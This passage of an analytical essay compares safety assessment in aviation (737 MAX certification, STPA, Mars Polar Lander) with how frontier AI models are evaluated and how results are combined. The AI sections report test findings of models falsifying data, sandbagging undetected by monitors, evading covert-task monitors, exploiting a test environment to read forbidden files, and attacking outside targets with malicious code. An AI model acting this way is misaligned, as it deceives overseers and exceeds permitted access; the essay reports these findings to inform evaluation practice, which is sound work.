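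Knowledge was also split inside the FAA between staff who certify the design and staff, including experienced pilots, who evaluate training and everyday operation. Around the time Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, someone removed the description of MCAS from the draft manual for crews, without a formal process to make sure all the specialists agreed. The board that assessed pilot training therefore did not fully know what MCAS did and could not tell that information was missing.

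### Delegation to Boeing

Boeing's unit for making certification decisions on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and more later. It first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS but then delegated those too.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but the details reached different groups in pieces, and the hazard assessment arrived too late to influence the design. The team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA. It did not object to delegation itself, which is common around the world.

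The team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabiliser to change how the control column felt, a use the regulations did not anticipate. If the FAA's technical staff had understood this, they would probably have asked for a special analysis, which might have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

### Was the method at fault?

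One view is that the assessment methods were inadequate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that testing and certification had not identified the accident scenarios, and took this as a sign that the methods needed to get better at finding interactions among systems. A report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations, and the report argued that two crashes of a compliant aeroplane showed that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed.

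The same two reports also support the opposite view, that existing methods would have been enough if people had fully applied them. The review team found that ARP4754A, industry guidance Boeing had agreed to follow, already explained how to assess changes to an aeroplane. Boeing also instructed its designers to try to remove a hazard, or protect against it in the design, before relying on pilots. The committee's staff blamed production pressure, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and an FAA that had grown too close to the company.

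Crew performance is a third point of dispute. Ethiopia's final report on Flight 302, published in December 2022, blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed about MCAS's role but said Ethiopia's investigators had given too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). The NTSB also complained that it had seen only an earlier draft before publication. France's accident investigators thought the crew's "inadequate actions" had contributed, particularly before MCAS first activated (AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*).

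The criticism of the Ethiopian crew is partly fair, because the FAA had ordered a revised procedure for this failure four months before the crash. But it does little to defend the safety assessment, which relied on pilots and so had to work for ordinary crews in difficult conditions. The NTSB found that the three crews who faced the failure responded in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions.

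Better use of existing methods would probably have exposed the link from one sensor to the stabiliser. An engineer who asked what a false angle-of-attack reading could do would have reached MCAS in a few steps, so missing the link looks mainly like a failure to apply the methods. Even so, the rating might not have changed, because FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond correctly. That faulty assumption looks mainly like a weakness in the methods themselves. The FAA and industry had warned in a joint 2002 study that there was no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design.

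### What changed afterwards

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it stops before the stabiliser overpowers the elevator. The warning that the sensors disagree now works on every MAX, and pilots must train in a simulator. The FAA made all the decisions about the new MCAS itself and spent more than 60,000 hours on the review before it lifted the grounding in November 2020.

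This time Boeing prepared an integrated safety assessment, which showed that a very unlikely fault in a flight control computer could also move the stabiliser. Safety would again have depended on the pilots responding quickly, so Boeing added a monitor that compares the two computers and shuts off false commands.

The FAA's advisory board noticed that the first version of the integrated assessment still did not formally consider how the spoilers worked with the trim system and MCAS. Boeing had studied some of these combinations separately, working up from individual failures. It then had to show that this work agreed with the analysis that started from the whole aeroplane.

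The NTSB recommended that manufacturers of large aeroplanes other than the MAX recheck assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to a failure, taking into account every alert that might accompany it. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test such assumptions.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move critical flight controls without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve the people who make delegated decisions, and must check assumptions about human behaviour before delegating the review of critical design features. The law also required the agency to reconsider the changed-product rule.

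Some of the reforms have taken years. The act required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, formal processes for finding and controlling risks across a company. The FAA issued the rule in 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply. The act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had modern crew-alerting systems. Congress then exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick-shaker warning.

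## Can an accident happen when no part has failed?

The MAX crashes began with a false sensor reading, but some accidents happen without any faulty part. Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), calls these component interaction accidents. Every part works as specified, and the harm comes from how the parts interact. Making the parts more reliable would not prevent such an accident, because none of them failed. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

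People's decisions can combine in the same way. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The loading ramp could not reach the upper car deck at high tide, so the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The car deck had no dividers, which made loading easy but let water spread. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light for them. Leveson argues that the people responsible for the ship, the harbour and the timetable each made sensible decisions given what they knew, but could not see how those decisions affected the others. The accident also involved an individual failure, because the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep.

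### Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's clearest example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), concluded that the engines had probably shut down too early.

The lander had to switch off its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs signalled contact. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing.

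The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt usually made the sensors briefly signal contact. A false signal that lasted 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two positive readings in a row. The software would then record a touchdown and keep that record after the signal stopped.

At 40 metres, the software began to act on the sensor readings. It first checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The false signals had ended about a minute earlier, so all three sensors passed. The software then shut down the engines because it still had the old record of a touchdown. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

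Nobody can confirm this, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The board had little doubt about the cause but could not rule out others. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one leg gave a long enough false signal.

The software met its own specification but violated a requirement for the lander as a whole. That requirement prohibited any use of the sensor data above a set height, originally 12 metres and later 40. It was meant to protect against false signals but did not mention them. Engineers left the restriction out when they wrote the separate requirements for the software, which the programmers followed.

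JPL describes several tests that came close to revealing the problem:

- In June 1997 engineers tested a leg and recorded the false signal. Two weeks later, other engineers reviewed the code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there.
- Testers checked what the software would do if a sensor was permanently stuck on. It correctly ignored that sensor, which gave engineers some confidence in the design.
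- In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the software running, but a wiring error kept them from seeing the sensors' response. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check the sensors, but did not unfold the legs again.

An engineer eventually found the flaw by accident while testing the next lander, and fixing it took one line of code. The engineer had pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines shut down prematurely.

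The Mars Polar Lander case supports Leveson's account of how accidents happen, but it does not show that older methods cannot find such flaws. Before the landing, more than 50 senior JPL experts had prepared a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal. They dismissed the concern after Lockheed Martin described the software and its testing. After the loss, investigators working from a fault tree found another logic error, which could have kept the lander from switching to its backup receiver. Leveson criticizes fault trees that consider only failed components, and these considered more than that.

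### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a more pessimistic conclusion after the Three Mile Island accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) summarise and criticise his theory in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow identified two dangerous properties of systems. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects others, so operators have little time to respond.

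Perrow argued that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, which he called "normal accidents". Extra safety devices may make things worse by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

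Dulac and colleagues agree that these properties are dangerous but reject the conclusion, because the only engineering remedy Perrow considered was redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Some protections, such as lifeboats, are useful even if nobody predicted the cause of the accident.

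The loss of Mars Polar Lander partly supports each side. One line of code would have removed the flaw, without any extra equipment. But the board found several other design weaknesses that could have caused the loss, so correcting this flaw might not have saved the mission.

Perrow's theory is also hard to test. Other researchers had cited aircraft carriers and air traffic control as complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues replied that these systems were loosely coupled, which would make them evidence for the theory. That may be right, but if analysts judge the coupling only after they have seen the safety record, no record could count against the theory.

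### Accidents as a problem of control

Leveson (2004) argued that the usual accident models, which treat an accident as a chain of events, work well for broken parts and fairly simple systems but not for many newer systems. In Leveson's own model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen because nothing adequately limits how the parts behave and interact. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Tutorial*, describes this as treating accidents as a control problem.

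A controller can be a computer program, a pilot or a manager. It gives commands to a process, receives feedback, and has a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. A command can be correct according to the process model but dangerous if the model is wrong. For example, Mars Polar Lander's software had a record of touchdown while the lander was still 40 metres up.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this model to find hazards. It looks for unsafe commands and interactions, even when no part has failed. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* (2018) claims that STPA can reveal problems early in development that engineers previously found only once a system was in use. Analysts have applied it mainly in industries such as aviation, and more recently to AI, as in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

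*Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (Van Houdt and Thomas, 2025) illustrates the method's four steps with an automatic system that shuts down a jet engine stuck at high thrust. If pilots abandon a take-off and one engine keeps pushing, the aeroplane could run off the runway.

The analyst first defines the losses to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the aeroplane, and the hazards that could lead to them. The two hazards that matter here are leaving the runway and having too little thrust to keep flying.

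The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. The pilots use levers to set the thrust they want. The shutdown system compares that setting with the actual thrust and can order the engine's computer to stop the engine. It also needs feedback on whether the aeroplane is on the ground.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

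| Problem with the shutdown command | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An engine sticks at high thrust during an abandoned take-off, and the system leaves it running | Aeroplane leaves the runway |
| Wrongly given | The system shuts down an engine in flight | Too little thrust to keep flying |
| Wrong time | The system acts only after the aeroplane is going too fast to stop | Aeroplane leaves the runway |
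| Wrong duration | The command ends before the engine has stopped | Aeroplane leaves the runway |

Finally, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could occur. For the system to shut down an engine in flight, its process model would have to wrongly show both that the aeroplane was on the ground and that the engine was stuck.

The analyst asks how this could happen without a failure. An engine takes time to slow down, so if a pilot pulls the levers back quickly, the actual thrust briefly stays above the requested thrust. The readings for both are correct, but they look like those from a stuck engine. The software might also use a poor rule for deciding that the aeroplane is on the ground, such as one based only on height. Engineers could then require the system to allow for the time an engine needs to slow down and to use better evidence that the aeroplane has landed.

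Van Houdt and Thomas report a similar flaw in a real aircraft. Under certain conditions, moving the levers faster than usual could make three systems interact and shut down both engines, even though no part had failed. Regulators had already certified the design, and the aircraft was in service.

### How does STPA compare with older methods?

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the FAA, summarises 60 evaluations and uses of STPA. In one from 2014, Rolls-Royce applied the method to an engine control system that had already passed the standard analyses, independent reviews and two years of flight tests. The company found a single cause that could lead to catastrophe and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and had to change the design.

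Regulators approved systems with the same purpose on other aircraft without an STPA. In 2016 and again in 2018, such a system shut down both engines of an aeroplane, though neither event caused an accident. According to Van Houdt and Thomas, the flaws exactly matched the earlier STPA findings. But they note that the design in the 2018 event violated existing regulations, so applying those rules more strictly might have been enough to catch that design.

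Some of the studies compared methods directly. In 2020, expert teams separately analysed a cooling system using STPA, fault trees or failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The real system had been involved in serious incidents that the teams did not know about, and only STPA revealed the design flaws behind them. This is a good way to compare methods because the incidents provide an independent check on the results. But the study covered only one system, so the result may not apply to others, and differences in skill between the teams could also have affected it.

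A 2017 study compared STPA with functional hazard assessment (FHA) for an unmanned aircraft that detects and avoids other traffic. Separate teams used the two methods, and the researchers sorted unsafe coordination between controllers into nine types. The FHA missed five types, which made up about 45% of the known scenarios. In the other four types, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had found. Together, the missed scenarios would be about three-quarters of the known total.

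These percentages probably exaggerate STPA's advantage. The researchers had extended STPA to deal with coordination, and they used its results as the standard for judging the FHA. A comparison that started from the FHA's list of hazards might have shown gaps in the STPA.

Researchers at Beihang University in China found that fault trees and FMEA had been ineffective against the problems behind 20 serious flight-safety events, and that STPA identified what those methods had missed. The defence company L3Harris reported finding relevant hazards six times faster with STPA than with standard techniques.

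In the FAA's own evaluation of STPA, about 20 specialists learned the method and applied it to systems that regulators had already approved. The specialists came from the FAA, EASA, Brazil's aviation regulator, NASA and the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Thomas and Van Houdt report that they found real flaws that other teams using existing methods had missed.

In a survey afterwards, all the specialists said STPA was better at identifying critical assumptions about people and automation, and 87% wanted it included in safety assessments. When asked whether it would catch the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% did not answer. These percentages would fit a group of only 16 people. The specialists had also discussed the crashes before they answered, and Leveson warns in her book that people who know how an accident happened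 tend to overestimate how easily others could have foreseen it.

Hindsight also limits what Lopes Rose's MIT thesis, *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (2024), can establish. Lopes Rose studied the MAX accidents and identified four weaknesses in the industry's guidance. It did not integrate human factors well, gave little help in identifying assumptions, and had limited ability to capture both causes other than failures and complex chains of influence, such as feedback loops. Lopes Rose then applied STPA to the same aircraft systems and found that it could help with all four. This is good evidence that STPA can represent such accidents, but weaker evidence that analysts using it would have predicted them.

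Many of these comparisons come from people with a stake in the method. Thomas wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, who also supervised Rose's thesis. Most of the 60 examples in the FAA report come from presentations at workshops for STPA users, and almost all are favourable. The presentations rarely mention hazards that older methods found and STPA missed, or how many STPA scenarios turned out not to matter. The flaws that analysts found in certified aircraft are still important, but the evidence for adding STPA to existing methods is much stronger than the evidence for replacing them with it.

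### What STPA leaves out

STPA does not produce probabilities, so an engineer who finds 30 ways for a system to behave unsafely still has to decide which to fix first. A list of scenarios also can't show that a catastrophic condition is rare enough to meet the FAA's limit. Some users add their own ranking. Berger's *STPA Guide* (2023), written for the Finnish research centre VTT, offers optional extensions that draw on risk priority numbers, the scores FMEA analysts use to rank failures.

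Leveson argues that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) leaves out factors that analysts cannot quantify. One example is a US Air Force system with a main relief valve and a backup. An operator ordered the main valve to open, and the indicator lights showed that it had. But the lights were wired to show only that power had reached the valve, which was still closed. The operator did not open the backup, so the system exploded. In a detailed PRA, analysts had correctly calculated that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but they had not considered the wiring. Leveson argues that if they had noticed this mistake, the right response would have been to correct it, not to estimate its probability.

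This argument is convincing when a flaw is cheap to fix. It is less helpful to a plant owner who must choose between a higher sea wall and better fire barriers, because that choice depends on how likely floods and fires are.

Leveson also objects that risk analysts treat related failures as independent. Before the chemical accident at Bhopal in India, several safety devices were out of action at the same time, and Leveson attributes this to shared engineering and management decisions. Beta factors allow for some shared causes, but the records used to estimate them may come from better-run plants.

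The quality of an STPA also depends on who does it. Thomas and Van Houdt say a team needs an expert facilitator, typically someone with years of experience leading large STPA projects. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that did not meet its sponsor's expectations even though the team was very talented. Fault trees depend on the analyst too, but regulators have much more experience reviewing them.

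It is also hard to know when to stop. The four types of unsafe command give the third step some structure, but each command can be unsafe in many situations, and each situation can have many causes. In the engine example, Van Houdt and Thomas list eight unsafe uses of one command and leave out others to save time. A PRA can also grow without limit, but its analysts can agree to drop combinations below a certain frequency. STPA has no equivalent cutoff, so a team may stop because it has run out of time or ideas.

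### Using both

Some engineers use STPA to look for ways an accident could happen and, where they have suitable data, fault trees or PRA to estimate how likely it is. In 2022 the helicopter maker Bell reported using STPA alongside standard civil and military methods for a future aircraft that could fly with or without a pilot. The team found STPA most useful where the design was immature or the interactions were complex.

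Bell's engineers had planned to add the STPA findings to their standard analyses, but they found that an FHA could not represent some of the unsafe behaviour that STPA had revealed. An integrator who accepts results only in the older format could therefore lose the findings that most justified using STPA.

Aviation bodies have begun to recognise STPA, but unevenly. In January 2024, an ICAO panel issued *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)*, which gives guidance on it. SAE's aircraft safety committee, which writes ARP4754 and ARP4761, then voted on an STPA standard. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (2025) reports that 48 of the 80 members who voted approved it, 12 votes short of the required 75%. All 32 opponents suggested wording they could accept, so at least some of the disagreement was about what the standard should say rather than whether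 to have one.

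## Who evaluates AI models, and who combines the results?

Companies that develop AI models run most safety tests themselves, bring in outside specialists for others, and decide whether to release the model. The developer is therefore the integrator, as the manufacturer is in aviation. But the FAA must approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers, while outside evaluators of AI models give developers evidence and advice and cannot stop a release.

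### The evaluators

Most outside evaluators specialise. METR measures how well models work on their own, especially at AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage by models. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe, and Irregular tests how well models can hack.

Government institutes test models on a wider range of questions. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had tested its model Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Less than two months later, OpenAI published the institute's findings on whether GPT-6 Astra stays within the limits of its task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that both institutes depend on companies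 for access.

Developers publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, both from September 2026, illustrate how much specialists get to see. The public can use Claude Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards under the name Claude Fable 5.1.

| Evaluator | What it tested | Access | Time |
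|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research | The model with its reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview | 10 business days |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage by Astra | A near-final version, with its reasoning visible for two days | 3 days |
| SecureBio | Astra's biological skills and safeguards | Pre-release versions, including one trained not to refuse requests, and two with safeguards | Not given |
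| Irregular | Astra's hacking skills | Isolated test systems without public internet access | Not given |
| UK AISI | Whether Astra attacks forbidden targets or sabotages safety research | Simulated tasks, with its reasoning visible | Not given |

Three days can be too short to learn much. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, however, Astra mentioned in about half of Apollo's samples that it was being tested, and a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

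### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI compares test results with the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI judged that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

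The mixed evidence behind the cybersecurity rating shows why an integrator is needed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest style, which use real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it had not successfully attacked any fully hardened target.

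OpenAI's own experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a browser, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

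The Critical threshold applies to hardened systems, so Irregular's tests alone would have been weak grounds for a Critical rating. The two teams used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI chose the higher rating, which seems right. One successful attack shows that a model has an ability even if other attacks fail, since those may fail only because the testers didn't give the model enough time or help.

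In biology, OpenAI combined SecureBio's findings with its own tests, red-teaming and earlier laboratory studies. Astra passed OpenAI's indicative threshold on three of four tests for the High level, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. SecureBio also tested the safeguards separately and found that they refused 83% of the requests it thought they should refuse and allowed 95% of the harmless ones.

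OpenAI staff then wrote a report on whether the safeguards were good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership made the decision. The public can read only a summary, because the full report contains details that could help attackers.

A developer can also decide against a general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model's capabilities had increased so much. Anthropic instead let a limited group of partners use it for cyber defence.

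### How Anthropic uses outside findings

METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers. It added that its work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Anthropic made that comparison itself. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or have dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold, mainly because staff who had used the model extensively did not find it close to replacing them. METR's findings are consistent with that judgement, as Anthropic said, but METR assessed the model's skills, and much of Anthropic's evidence about the pace of its own research is confidential.

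Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models at a given time and explain how their capabilities, the main threats and the safeguards relate to one another. In the system card for each new model, Anthropic then states whether the latest report still holds. This is the more developed way of combining results in the two cards, because a reader can trace a test result to a particular claim and then to a risk rating.

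For example, the August 2026 risk report argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Mythos 5.1 then did 1.6 to 2.1 times better than Mythos Preview on one test of completing hidden tasks without being caught. Anthropic kept the claim, partly because it now uses a stronger AI model as a monitor. But Mythos 5.1 evaded the stronger monitor 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 14% with it, while Mythos Preview had evaded the older monitor at most 15% of the time. The new monitor therefore made up for the model's greater skill only when Mythos 5.1 used extended reasoning.

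Anthropic could still reasonably conclude that the overall risk was low, because its argument also rests on several other claims. But Anthropic both wrote the argument and judged it, and an outsider might have given the 22% more weight.

### Who looks at risks that cross domains?

Both companies rate each kind of risk separately, but they also consider some combinations. OpenAI assesses whether a criminal could use Astra to carry out a cyberattack, and whether Astra could attack a system without being asked to. The second risk depends on both the model's hacking skill and its alignment, so specialists in either one would see only part of the risk.

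Two tests of this second danger had quite different results. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden target in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55% of runs, and Astra never did.

UK AISI simulated hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the test, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project under a fake identity. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly prohibited it. UK AISI was unsure what these results meant for real use, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated.

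OpenAI included the institute's findings in the body of the system card but not in the seven-point overview at the front. In the overview, OpenAI says that Astra is better at respecting security boundaries, which is true compared with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. But someone who read only the overview would not learn that a government institute had seen Astra attack outside targets in 12% of runs under one set of instructions.

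*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside commentary, also disputes OpenAI's reading of its own evidence, arguing that some behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign.

Some findings in one domain affect how far the tests in all the others can be trusted. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, Astra could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect it. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted. But if a model did hide its skills, it could get falsely reassuring results in biology, hacking and AI research at the same time. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure of the tests, and a biologist who looked only at the biology scores could not detect it.

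Specialists can also find problems outside their own subject. While testing Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in the test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and included it in its alignment assessment. The information reached the right people because the partner reported it and one company was responsible for the whole assessment.

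### What specialisation gains and loses

The case for specialists is strongest where few people know enough to write a good test. Virologists who had doctorates or were training for them wrote and reviewed the 322 questions about laboratory problems in SecureBio's virology test. Thirty-six experts then took the test to set a baseline. Irregular has to recognise real, previously unknown security flaws and report them safely to the companies affected. One organisation would find it hard to do both jobs well.

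Secrecy is another reason. OpenAI shares its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only with selected outsiders, because publishing them could help an attacker. Government staff with security clearance can also use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that most private evaluators never see.

A disadvantage is that specialists' results can be difficult to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI both use SecureBio's virology test, but Anthropic considers a score notable at 22.1%, the experts' average, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A model that scored 25% would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Today's models score far above both, so the difference no longer affects this test's result, but a similar difference would matter for a new test that models were only beginning to pass.

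One model can have several scores on the same test. OpenAI gives Astra 55.8% on the virology test, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct answers. SecureBio leaves refusals out and gives a pre-release version 57.8%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found similar differences between developers in an earlier generation of reports. It also checked the reports against STREAM, a list of details that readers need to interpret a test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 no more than 11 of 23.

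Companies can give similar names to quite different tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with Dyno Therapeutics on tests called "AAV capsid packaging prediction", in which a model predicts whether altered versions of a virus's outer shell will assemble properly. OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 examples with the answers, and it fell short of the company's threshold. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 no such examples and asked only whether it could beat a simple use of an existing protein model, which it did. Someone who compared the two cards might conclude that Mythos 5.1 was the more dangerous model, even though the models took different tests.

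OpenAI and SecureBio both ran the virology test on Astra. This duplication took up experts' time but provided a check on OpenAI's figure. The repeated hacking tests were more valuable because their results differed.

Specialists may also test something other than the final product. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards of GPT-5.5, and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS similarly covered an earlier revision of the software than the one the FAA certified.

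### Safety cases

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included it in their safety policies. A safety case could help to combine specialists' results because, unlike a list of test scores, it requires the author to explain how each result supports the overall claim.

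In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers have used safety cases. All three work at a University of York centre that trains researchers in safe AI. Their main objection is that AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because testers found no serious problem. Aerospace engineers test engines before use too, but their safety cases also rest on decisions they made throughout the design.

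They also criticize two proposals for reasons that matter for integration. One is to write a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of a model's development, even though decisions at that stage affect all the later ones. The other uses test evidence to support a claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient.

Feakins and colleagues would have developers start by identifying each hazard. Developers would then try to eliminate it, reduce the risk if they could not, and record who had accepted the risk that remained. They would keep the safety case up to date until the model was retired. The worked example is a safety case for the claim that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. It covers two hazardous events, one in which the model helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction and one in which it only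 pretends to share its developers' goals. For each, it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

Their criticism of the focus on deployment is persuasive, although company practice has partly changed. Astra, for example, had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI staff could use it widely, and the company now monitors its training runs for misbehaviour. The worked example also leaves some of the integration undone. A deceptive model might hide its knowledge of weapons, so evidence about deception affects how much to trust the weapons tests. A safety case with a separate branch for each hazard therefore needs an explicit link between the deception and weapons branches.

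It is also unclear what an AI safety case should have to prove. In established industries, standards and regulations help determine the safety requirements. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers have few such rules, so each company has to set many of its requirements itself.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has begun to require some of this. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess four systemic risks from their most advanced models: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must report the results to the EU's AI Office.

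The Code calls on companies to decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. The second judgement is the one most likely to be missing when specialists work separately. But each company chooses its own criteria, so it could meet this duty with a careful analysis of how the risks interact or with little more than a list of separate ratings.

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Code and a similar California law. Anthropic says outside evaluators contribute to its risk ratings and launch decisions under this framework. The ratings use Anthropic's own scale. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers for cyberattacks because it had not yet seen the model develop new kinds of attack, whereas OpenAI gave Astra its top rating. The two companies define their tiers differently, so the ratings alone aren't enough to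 tell which model is better at hacking.

### Audits of whole companies

Outside reviewers can also assess published system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, examined how transparent and verifiable the card was, but did not evaluate the models. Reviewers who rely on public documents can point out missing explanations but usually can't check what happened inside the company.

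*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to confidential information, including the inside of models, training records and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

This breadth is meant to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is drawing a conclusion about the whole from a test of one part. A model might pass every test and still cause harm because thieves stole it or staff used a more dangerous version internally. System cards cover some of these risks, but a specialist with a few days' access to one model is unlikely to notice them.

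The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more confidential information and a broader view of the company. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels.

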